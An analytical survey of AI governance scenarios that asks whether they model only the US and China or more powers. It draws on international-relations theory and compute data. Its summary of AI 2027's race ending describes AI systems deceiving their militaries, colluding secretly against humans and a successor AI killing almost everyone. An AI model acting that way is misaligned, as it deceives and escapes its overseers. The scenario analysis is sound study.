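# Two-Power and Many-Power Assumptions in AI Governance Scenarios

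## What it means to count the powers in an AI scenario

People who study AI governance, or how governments and other institutions can steer AI development, often work with scenarios, which are stories about how advanced AI might arrive and how states would respond. Many scenarios rest on a two-power assumption, in which the United States and China make the decisions that matter and other countries live with the results. Others rest on a many-power assumption, in which the European Union, the Gulf monarchies, India or an alliance of mid-sized states also has some ability to change the outcome. The disagreement has roots in international relations, where scholars have argued since the 1960s over what difference the number of great powers makes.

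### Scenarios and their casts

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses the definition of the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who defined a scenario as an imagined chain of events that helps its readers see what causes what and where someone has to make a choice. A scenario has to be plausible, in the weak sense that it could happen, whether or not it is likely. It also has to be consistent, relevant to a decision its readers face, and different in some way from what they already expect. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s. Its planners wrote scenarios that ranged from oil producers restricting supply to a future with no crisis, so Shell's leadership had already worked through a disruption of that kind when the 1973 embargo came.

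AI scenarios can be much more like novels. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, as they move towards superhuman AI, and it has two alternative endings. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which each player takes a role and pursues its goals, and on comments from more than 100 people. Unlike Shell's planners, the group was trying to predict the future, though it acknowledged that it had depicted only one of many possible futures.

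In practice, scenarios are useful mainly for preparation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for, such as a crisis over Taiwan. Planners work out responses to these contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out twenty policy options for Europe against five futures. These range from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement, and one of them is an arms race between the United States and China.

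A scenario can also test a single plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes writing a story in which the plan works, asking at every step "what happens next?" and whether any actor has failed to follow its incentives for no apparent reason. When the group tried this on its own idea of an agreement between the United States and China to pause development, it noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not yet exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to build it. The method's known weaknesses are that a story follows only one path, that it does not show which details the outcome depends on, and that people tend to rate a future as more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

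We can check whether an actor follows its incentives only if the writer has given it some. The actors whose decisions a scenario models, as opposed to those it only mentions, are its *cast*. *AI 2027* shows the White House, OpenBrain and the Chinese leadership weighing options and reacting to one another. It also mentions Britain and Taiwan. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with a British government institute before deployment, but it defined deployment so narrowly that London "remains in the dark". Later Washington gives limited access to its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to build goodwill. Taiwan matters as the site of TSMC, which makes most American AI chips, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island. The story does not depend on a choice made in London or Taipei in any of these episodes.

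Abdelwahed and colleagues, who built a program that generates scenarios, make the same distinction formally. Each actor in their model has an objective, and an event is either an action that an actor performs or a "happening" that nobody performs. Their simplified reconstruction of the Shell exercise treats the oil cartel as one actor, so the cartel can choose to impose an embargo. Its break-up can only be a happening, because the model contains no separate member states to decide on it. A country that an AI scenario doesn't treat as an actor is in much the same position. It suffers a blockade or passes a law only when the writer needs it to, and it never decides for itself how to respond to what Washington does.

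One reason not to include every power in a scenario is that the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and if each pair can be either at war or at peace, there are 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) possible combinations. Two states give one pair and two combinations. Six states give 15 pairs and 32,768 combinations, while a scenario workshop typically produces three to five narratives. The number of scenarios can still be manageable. Starting from the relations among six countries in January 2021 and allowing no more than five events, Abdelwahed and colleagues' program reached just eight outcomes, and each of the three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years was the end point of one of its scenarios. But a program can keep track of six countries more easily than the writer of a prose scenario, who has to give every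 added government motives and a plausible reaction to each turn of the plot.

The number of powers in a scenario also depends on its intended readers. Analysts judge a scenario's relevance by those readers' concerns. Sarma and colleagues, for example, address their recommendations mainly to American decision-makers. A scenario with few powers may therefore reflect its audience more than any theory of who has power, so a two-power scenario doesn't necessarily imply that other states are powerless.

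The subject here is states, though some analysts also count companies as actors. AI Futures Project, for example, names the US government, the companies and the Chinese Communist Party as actors whose reactions a plan should anticipate.

### Which states count as poles

In international relations, a *pole* is a state whose overall capabilities put it in the top rank of the international system. *Power polarity* is the number of poles, and it depends only on how capabilities are distributed among states. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. The Cold War is the standard bipolar case, with the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead of every other state.

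The most influential rule for counting powers comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in chapter 7 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz ranked states by their combined score on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence, so a state could not reach the top rank by excelling in only one of these. He reasoned that states have no higher authority to protect them and must use all their capabilities together to look after themselves, so those capabilities should not be weighed separately. He offered no formula for the total and thought common sense could settle which states were great powers.

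By this rule, a country does not become a pole by making the best chips, having cheap electricity for data centres, or even training the best AI model in the world. Scholars also disagree about how many poles exist today. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only pole, with China clearly below it. Randall Schweller, in a 2026 book, describes an "unbalanced bipolarity", and John Mearsheimer saw a shift towards multipolarity as early as 2019. Someone could therefore accept that AI has two leading states but reject the claim that the world has two poles, or the reverse.

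*Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979), published in the same year as Waltz's book, offers a rival account of power as getting another actor to do something it would not otherwise do. Baldwin argues that a statement about power is incomplete until it specifies or implies who is influencing whom, and about what, because a country "may be weak in one situation but strong in another". When a strong state fails to get its way, people usually conclude that it used its power badly. Baldwin's alternative explanation is that its strengths were suited to a different situation, like a strong bridge hand in a game of poker.

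The argument depends on how easily one kind of power converts into another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state with a nuclear deterrent has no comparable way to exchange it for the leadership of the Third World. Baldwin ranks money, information and a reputation for credible threats fairly high in convertibility, but no political resource comes close to money. One of his examples is the oil embargo of 1973, when the Arab exporters together affected the foreign policy of a top-ranked state, though none of them was near that rank by Waltz's criteria.

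The nearest equivalent in AI may be the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Europe 2031*, a scenario of June 2026 told from Europe's side, depicts a continent that "holds few of the cards", and Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, identifies ASML as Europe's one point of leverage. The Netherlands would rank low on almost every item in Waltz's list, but it could still matter more than countries many times its size in determining who can manufacture AI chips. By Baldwin's reasoning, however, that influence does not extend to whether Washington and Beijing go to war. An asset can also become a liability, as when ASML is eventually seized in *Europe 2031*.

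Waltz and Baldwin contradict each other less than they seem to. Baldwin observes that much balance-of-power theory tacitly assumes that the capacity to win wars is what counts, and if the contingency is a great war, adding up everything a state has is a sensible way to rank it. Baldwin's own approach is less simple. He quotes Harold and Margaret Sprout, who say that estimating every state's capabilities in every imaginable contingency would involve millions of combinations, so the analyst has to eliminate the remote ones until a hard core is left. A scenario writer would therefore list the decisions that determine how the story unfolds and work out which governments could change each one.

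This reasoning might fail if advanced AI turned out to be the convertible resource that Baldwin thought politics lacked. Defence officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberspace, and that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. If the leaders in AI could convert their lead into military, economic and diplomatic superiority at will, they would soon be the poles, and a monopoly on chip-making machines would matter little by comparison. Much of the disagreement over which powers to include in a scenario depends on how far each writer believes AI could be converted in this way.

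### Poles and camps

Newspapers also use "bipolar" for a world divided into two hostile camps, which is a different condition. *Bloc polarity* is how far states are grouped into opposed camps, whatever their capabilities. Wayman calls this cluster polarity in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), and describes an extreme case in which nearly every state belongs to one of two tightly packed groups, with high hostility between the groups and almost no states in the middle. Power bipolarity requires only that two hostile states be so far ahead of the rest that they can defend themselves without help. Wayman's example is the American and Soviet nuclear forces of the 1960s, each able to retaliate after a first strike.

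Wayman's examples from European history fill all four possible combinations:

| | Two opposed camps | Looser or more numerous camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Two poles** | Early 1950s | Early 1970s |
| **Three or more poles** | Second World War | From 1919 to the rise of Hitler |

The top row is the most instructive for AI. Between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the two superpowers remained the only poles, but the camps around them loosened, partly because the alliances changed and more because trade and other economic ties shifted. In the Second World War, by contrast, almost every important state had joined one of two coalitions, while Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each needed the others to survive.

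In a study of war, Wayman also measured the two properties among the major powers from 1815 to 1965. One measure was the top two powers' share of the major powers' total capabilities. The other compared the number of separate blocs and unattached powers with the number there would have been if no blocs had formed. The correlation between the two measures was 0.01, so knowing one gave no help in guessing the other. Defence pacts are a rough proxy for friendship and hostility, and Wayman presents the results as preliminary. Other scholars have found that the two properties moved together during the Cold War, and Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing argued that two dominant powers tend to draw lesser states into camps around them. That may well be right for the late 1940s, but one case is too little evidence to assume the same for the 2020s.

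### Three questions and two positions

A reader of any AI scenario should keep three questions apart:

- How many states lead in AI? This is a matter of who has the best models and the means to build the next ones.
- How many camps are there? The answer depends on alliances, trade and whose technology other countries use.
- How many states can change an outcome? No single number will do here, since a state that could block the supply of chips may have no say at all in whether a treaty holds.

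The number of leading states, the number of camps, and the number of states with influence are easy to confuse. Clingendael's *White Flag Festival*, a 2025 scenario from a Dutch institute of international relations, begins with the United States and China as the only states that possess highly advanced AI, and with all others "entirely dependent on one or both". The scenario therefore has two leaders, but the number of camps is open, since a country that depends on both has not joined either. It is also unclear whether dependent countries lose all influence. The oil importers of 1973, for example, could have disputed that dependence has this effect.

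The strongest version of the two-power position accepts that other countries have useful assets, but holds that when the stakes are high enough, Washington and Beijing will override, buy off or outpace them, so modelling their decisions adds little but length. Supporters of the many-power position can accept that only two states lead, but they argue that some states without a leading AI developer have a market, supplier, site or rule that the leaders need, and could use it to change what happens. *Europe 2031* shows how close the two positions can be. It depicts Europe as weak, as a two-power writer might, but proposes a coalition of middle powers that pool their bargaining strength.

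Two-power and many-power scenarios differ on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. Two of these are whether a world with two dominant powers is less prone to large war than a world with several, and whether two governments can reach and keep an agreement on AI more easily than a larger group could. The rest concern particular states: whether European regulation changes what American and Chinese developers do, whether data centres in the Gulf give their hosts any independence, whether India and others can avoid choosing a side, and whether middle powers can act together when one of the two leading powers offers each of them a separate deal.

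## Which states published AI scenarios include, and why

*AI 2027* names Britain, India, Israel, Russia and Taiwan as well as the United States and China, and most other AI scenarios mention several countries in passing. The claim that most scenarios contain only the United States and China is therefore false if taken literally. A more interesting, narrower claim is that only two governments make choices in these scenarios, or that only two make choices that affect the ending.

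### Four publications compared

The table below tests the narrower claim on four publications that appeared between April 2025 and July 2026: *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, *The future of AI* and *Europe 2031*. *AI 2027* has two endings. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes how governments could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five futures, which differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or several control its development. The table includes two of these, Plateau and Big AI. It omits CFG's arms race because that scenario has two powers by design and so cannot test the claim.

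Two influential works are missing because they mainly argue for a policy rather than follow a chain of events. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that rival states deter one another from bids for AI dominance. Both focus on the rivalry between the United States and China. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is missing because it profiles its futures on six axes, such as capability and cooperation, and readers cannot tell from a low cooperation score which government refused to cooperate.

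In the table, a government counts as making decisions if the story shows it choosing between courses of action, not just reacting in passing. It counts as changing the ending if a different choice by that government, with everything else unchanged, would probably have led to a different ending. The second test requires some judgement, especially for *Europe 2031*.

| Scenario | States named | Governments that make decisions | Governments that change the ending |
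|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, race ending | United States, China, Taiwan, Russia, Britain and other Five Eyes members, India, Israel, European states | United States, China | United States, China |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same, with the Middle East, Africa and South America as regions | United States, China | United States, China |
| CFG, Plateau, "A bright winter" | United States, China, EU and its members | United States, China, EU members | None (AI hits technical limits) |
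| CFG, Plateau, "Decentralised mayhem" | United States, China, EU, NATO members | United States, China, EU | United States, China, EU |
| CFG, Big AI | United States, China, European states | Mainly the United States | Companies more than governments |
| *Europe 2031* | United States, China, the Netherlands, Germany, France, other EU members | United States, China, EU and several members | United States, China (Europe through earlier failures to act) |
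| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | United States, China, states that host chip suppliers | United States, China | United States, China |

The claim that AI scenarios assume two powers is accurate for the AI Futures Project's stories and partly accurate for *Europe 2031*, in which European governments make many decisions but cannot determine how the story ends.

In Plateau's "Decentralised mayhem", the EU has as large a part as the United States or China. Governments decline to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. EU governments are especially reluctant because their public services have come to rely on these models. After a research collective strips the safeguards from one of them and a wave of hacking follows, the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing models above a certain size.

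In these four publications, the more powerful AI becomes, the fewer governments matter. In CFG's Plateau, defence analysts conclude that AI will not give anyone a decisive military edge, talk of an arms race fades, and one EU member's top company nearly catches up with the American and Chinese leaders. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a lead of a few months could decide a war, and no third country is close to catching up. If this pattern is general, much of the disagreement about which states to include is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

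The set is too small to show what most scenarios do. It contains no scenario from China, India or Africa, where writers might well choose different protagonists. The scenarios are also not all independent. *Europe 2031* acknowledges *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and thanks the team behind it, so some of the resemblance between them may come from borrowing a successful format.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

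The story begins with a large American advantage. In mid-2026, export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's General Secretary, who has long preferred factories to software, commits to AI. He begins to nationalise AI research, brings the best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, and builds a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. Chinese intelligence also plans to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the numbers that make up the trained system, but expects to succeed only once, so it has to choose when to try.

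China steals Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research, in February 2027. The US President retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its new site from outside networks. Both countries also move military forces around Taiwan. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails. Its spies collect algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the AI Futures Project explains that these are of little use to a country without a notable AI project of its own.

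By August, AI systems have multiplied the speed of research by 25 in America and by ten in China. American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's compute and China holds 10 per cent. The White House tightens export restrictions again and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. The Chinese government, which expects to lose, approaches American diplomats about arms control without success.

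In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. European leaders accuse Washington of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. No other episode involves so many governments, and it has no visible effect. A committee of OpenBrain executives and American officials makes the next decision by a 6–4 vote, and the scenario splits into two branches depending on which side wins. In the branch where the committee votes to slow down, the AI Futures Project attributes the result to public pressure and the members' own fears, and does not cite foreign governments as a factor.

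In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. China is soon three months behind and offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. Its leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow him, and Chinese researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans want negotiations, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

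The AI systems then take over the diplomacy. During 2028 each country's AI convinces its military that the other side is building terrible new weapons, while the two systems secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and serve both nations. But Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems and kills almost everyone in 2030. Other countries are onlookers, and the AI Futures Project writes that the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror".

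In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and loses its lead. The President uses emergency economic powers to close five rival American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection body, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and they agree to none of these. Two months later an AI adviser sets out the President's options, and he picks the one summarised as "We win, they lose".

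AI 2027 covers the reactions of other regions in one short paragraph. Russia hints at countermeasures, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, which they lack the capability to build, and the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily. In July 2028 China's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space, and the American AI accepts. Chinese leaders are told only about a peace treaty, while U.S. leaders know about the whole deal. Around 2030 a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections in China, and countries join a world government under United Nations branding and, in the AI Futures Project's words, "obvious U.S. control".

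Even the two leading governments have lost control of events by the last chapters, since both treaties are bargains between two AI systems. To make a difference, a third country would have to act by about the end of 2027, while human officials are still making decisions. The foreign leaders hold their summits in the months before then.

### The plot of *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031* has eight authors, who come from AI research, think tanks and investment. Several have advised European governments. They tell the story through Caroline Dubois, a French official in the European Commission's trade department, and Christian Vogt, a German friend who runs an AI company in San Francisco.

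The first part of *Europe 2031* retells real events from January 2025 to June 2026. When the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap and capable model, Caroline's colleagues conclude that Europe can catch up without huge data centres. The scenario puts AI computing capacity at that point at 17.3 gigawatts in the United States and 1.4 in Europe. A summit in Paris produces a €200 billion EU fund, most of it repackaged money or hoped-for private investment. The Commission bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude on work devices, so most of the people who are supposed to regulate the leading models have no experience with them. By mid-2026, Europe controls 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States controls 80 per cent. A new American review process also lets Washington choose which foreign partners see the most advanced models first.

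In the fictional part, each European decision makes the next one harder. In 2027, Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI. Organisations that have already switched have weaker defences when a wave of ransomware arrives, and they pay the ransoms. In 2028, the United States presses the Netherlands to stop ASML from exporting its older chip-printing machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and the Dutch give in without Europe getting anything in return.

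A shortage of compute leads the United States to ration access to its best AI by country in 2029. Most of Europe is in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. The EU considers using its "trade bazooka", a legal power to retaliate against economic pressure, but the vote falls short of the required qualified majority. In 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and converts their plants into robot factories, while China extends credit across the continent to draw Europe away from Washington.

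The White House sees Europe drifting towards China and in 2031 issues an ultimatum for control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, hand the future to China, or decline in isolation. The scenario opens at this moment, with Caroline in a Washington bathroom while six people down the corridor decide what will happen to Europe. She suspects that nothing she has said will matter.

In *Europe 2031*, the EU is the protagonist, but the United States and China decide the outcome. American officials ration compute and demand ASML, and Chinese lending helps to prompt the demand. By design, European governments affect the ending mainly through what they failed to do years earlier. *Europe 2031* blames institutions that rely on consensus and careful procedure, and its recommendations, including a coalition of middle powers, assume that Europe could still change course in 2026.

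The ability to act as one seems to be a large part of why a scenario includes a state as a power. Compute alone doesn't explain why China is a power in *AI 2027* and Europe a victim in *Europe 2031*, since both have small shares beside America's. In mid-2026 China has 12 per cent of the world total in *AI 2027*, and Europe has five per cent in *Europe 2031*, although these estimates come from different authors and may not be strictly comparable. China can put almost all of its compute behind one company, which the AI Futures Project describes as its only advantage, whereas the EU can't assemble a majority to retaliate when it is rationed.

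Some European researchers think *Europe 2031* underrates Europe's strengths. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that researchers at a conference in Leuven rejected the scenario's proposal to work with American companies on data centres in Europe because they thought it ran contrary to Europe's real points of leverage. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, also said the scenario left out bright spots.

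### Why authors choose two

The simplest reason scenarios focus on the United States and China is that they have the most capable AI. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for American strategists, sorts possible worlds partly by whether China is racing to build the most advanced models. It justifies the focus on China by its position as America's "dominant competitor at the frontier", and adds that the scheme would need to adjust if other actors emerged. Even writers who reject the idea of a race tend to keep the same pair. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the two countries are on different paths with no single finish line, but still calls them "the world's two AI superpowers". Their lead is a good reason to include both, but a weaker reason to leave out the countries whose suppliers they both depend on.

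A second reason is that two rivals make a story easier to write and to follow. The AI Futures Project considers DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, to have strong projects, but *AI 2027* follows only one Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, and one leading American company, OpenBrain. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be close to the lead, so the group wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it. The group's willingness to add competitors suggests that the small cast of *AI 2027* was partly a simplification.

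Treating AI development as a race to superintelligence also limits what counts as an advantage. A large market or an irreplaceable factory matters only as far as it helps its owner move ahead in the race. Europe has both in *Europe 2031*, but neither gives it much influence.

The Cold War also offers a ready-made plot with two superpowers, an arms race and possibly a treaty. *AI 2027* draws on it openly. In the scenario, the mood in the White House is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War, and diplomats look to nuclear treaties as a starting point for controlling AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and other literature on how people justify this comparison and how others challenge it. It attributes the comparison largely to securitisation, the process by which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national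 security. AI lends itself to this because the same system can have civilian and military uses.

The critics whom He and Heeks review object that the narrative exaggerates China's capabilities, serves commercial interests and makes international cooperation harder. The first objection doesn't fit *AI 2027* very well, since China is behind for almost the whole story and stays close partly by stealing a model. It would apply if the theft or the rapid centralisation turned out to be unrealistic. He and Heeks's own concern is more relevant here. They argue that the two-sided framing may misrepresent how AI capabilities are distributed around the world, and ask researchers to study the strategies of third countries, including those in the Global South. Their paper is a literature review, so it can show that this gap exists, but not that including more countries would improve forecasts.

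Bryson and Malikova made a similar argument four years earlier in *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021). In the cold war narrative they describe, the contest is too important for other powers to ignore, but those powers can only take sides. They conclude that some of the claims behind the narrative rest on genuine security concerns, but that evidence for so extreme a division was lacking. Their evidence predates ChatGPT and the large investments that followed, so it can't be used to judge how concentrated AI is in 2026. But their description of the other powers closely fits the minor countries in *AI 2027*.

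Some technology executives and investors also promote the race narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message in early 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* soon afterwards. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. Companies that sell AI to the government, or want less regulation, have reasons to promote a story in which America must hurry. This doesn't make the story wrong, and there is no sign that such companies influenced the scenarios in the table. *Europe 2031* had no funding from the AI industry.

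Finally, authors write about the governments they know and hope to influence. The AI Futures Project is American, and its most detailed scenes take place in Washington and San Francisco. *Europe 2031* comes from people who have helped write European legislation and national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands, so its heroine is in Brussels. But two countries still decide the outcome in the story, and its writers say they want Europe to listen more closely to Silicon Valley.

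### Whether the scenarios feed the race

These stories could encourage the race their authors fear if people read them as warnings about China. An American official might finish *AI 2027* remembering mainly that Chinese spies stole the model. This concern is plausible because the scenario reached people in power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, as do Rodriguez and Cox in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario.

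Vance read *AI 2027*, but we can't infer from that what he concluded. *The Myth of the AI Race* recounts that the Trump administration's action plan, published three months after the scenario, treated AI as a contest with a single winner. The administration hardly needed a scenario to get this idea, since Wang's message was older than *AI 2027* and Bryson and Malikova were already disputing the Cold War story in 2021. At most, the scenario may have made an existing belief more vivid.

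AI 2027 supports more than one reading of whether America should race China. In the race ending, China's leader begs for a pause, an American president refuses, and everyone dies, which is hard to read as an argument for racing. The slowdown ending is a weaker warning, because the President chooses "We win, they lose" and the result is prosperity at home, democracy in China and a world government that America controls. A reader who wanted to race could take this as encouragement, provided that American engineers fixed their AI first.

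The AI Futures Project says that it did not intend this. It calls *AI 2027* "not a recommendation or exhortation", and it offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It also says that it does not endorse many of the actions in either ending, and that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about making AI safe. These caveats are clear, but a busy official may not remember them. Unlike *AI 2027*, which is meant as a prediction, *Europe 2031* is meant to "shake the continent into action".

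*AI 2040* presents the AI Futures Project's recommendation. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. The group wants a deal among all major powers and, according to Axios, would like to spread power across more companies and countries. Asked about the difficult politics, Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

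The plan summarized in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers the charge of promoting a race but still assumes two powers. The United States and China make the agreement and inspect the chips. The summary places any chip companies and factories outside the two countries in "client states kept on very short leashes", and the two governments tell those companies which customers they may supply.

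## The case for modelling only the United States and China

Leicht's *The Awareness Gap*, an essay on mid-sized countries, sums up a common view of international AI policy as "a tale of two cities". The view is that the United States and China have so much more compute, talent and state capacity than anyone else that getting their policies right means getting the whole international order right. Leicht disputes this, but many analysts accept it, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". The case has four parts: AI resources are concentrated in two countries, AI may advance too fast for others to catch up, other countries depend on the two leaders, and a model should leave out whatever doesn't change its result.

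### How concentrated AI is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch works from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the concentration is increasing. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker models.

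We can use these figures to check *Europe 2031*, which gives the United States 80 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and Europe 5 per cent. Eighty per cent is a little high if we count chips by location, but more plausible if we count them by owner, because American companies also run data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This share excludes SpaceX, which owns the largest AI data centre in the world.

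The European figure is about right. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of Epoch's data, puts the EU at under 5 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which explains the scenario's numbers, estimates about 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. But this estimate counts all data centres located in Europe, including some owned by American companies, so the scenario's phrase "controlling just five per cent" probably overstates Europe's position.

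The forecast also has the American share falling to a little under 70 per cent by 2031. China's share, measured by electric power, rises from 11 to 15 per cent, and all other countries together reach about 16 per cent. If the scenario's figure of 80 per cent for today's American share is right, those other countries now have about 9 per cent, so their share would nearly double even in a scenario about European decline.

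American companies design most of the chips too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the remainder to Google and Amazon. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a small but growing share. As for frontier models, Poleg finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the computing power used to train the models in an Epoch database.

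Investment is much more lopsided. Shimabukuro (2026) cites Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, about 23 times China's total. The comparison excludes Chinese state spending, so the real gap is probably smaller, but company budgets also differ widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in one year.

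These numbers are good evidence that no third country is about to lead in AI, though a country can have influence without leading.

### Why speed would exclude latecomers

If AI systems do AI research, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and the leader's advantage can grow while others are still organising a response. American research in *AI 2027* reaches 25 times the ordinary pace, at which two weeks of work would produce about as much progress as a year normally does.

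A country that wanted to join at that point would first need a data centre to run its models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* finds that the buildings at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, took an average of about two years to go from a bare shell to full operation. In that time, a leader working 25 times faster would do the equivalent of 50 years of research. The real multiplier would not stay constant, but even a much smaller one would leave a newcomer decades behind.

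On this view, a third state matters only if it can notice what is happening, decide and act before the two leaders settle the outcome. Large building programmes are unlikely to finish in time. Europe 2031 assumes that if Europe had decided in 2026 to triple its share of compute, most of the extra capacity would have arrived in 2030 or 2031.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar assumption in two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead over China in AI, and in the other, China is close to the frontier. The company warns that the chance to lock in a lead may not last long. It has a commercial interest in this warning because it is asking for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors' access to chips.

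The speed argument depends on when the acceleration comes as well as how steep it is. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that AI will match humans at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They agree that Europe is behind and has limited leverage. But if AI reaches that level in 2040, a government that starts now has time to build several generations of data centres, so they recommend preparation.

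A fast takeoff also hurts some strategies more than others. A country that has to build something needs years, but one that supplies something the leaders need, such as chip-making equipment, could withhold it within days. So even a very fast takeoff doesn't exclude these suppliers, at least until the leaders have learned to do without them.

### Why other countries' choices might follow from the leaders'

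Low (2025), in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly*, accepts that other countries have important niches. Taiwan makes the chips, Japan leads in robotics and the EU has a global role in regulation. But Low argues that these niches depend on infrastructure that the United States and China ultimately control, and that population, network effects and capital costs will preserve this dependence. A single chip factory, for example, often costs more than $10 billion. Low therefore expects no multipolar AI world "anytime soon".

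Singapore is Low's example of a small country that does well under these conditions. It does not try to be self-sufficient and acts as a neutral hub, where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei. Low is right to present this as a success, but it lasts only as long as the United States and China allow their companies to work in the same city.

The diffusion framework, an American rule from the end of the Biden administration, illustrates dependence better. It sorted countries into three tiers and limited chip exports accordingly. India was in the second tier and the EU was split between tiers, which threatened any large joint European project. Leicht was struck that the affected governments did not take up the matter at the highest level. Their position improved only when the Trump administration withdrew the rule. Decisions made in Washington had twice changed most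 countries' access to chips, the most important resource in AI.

Leicht notes one exception, the United Arab Emirates, whose negotiations over a chip deal helped to bring down the rule. Taiwan is a problem for Low's version of the argument. A regulator or a robot maker might simply depend on American infrastructure, but Taiwan and the United States depend on each other, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. A two-power model could still work if Taiwan never used its position to bargain.

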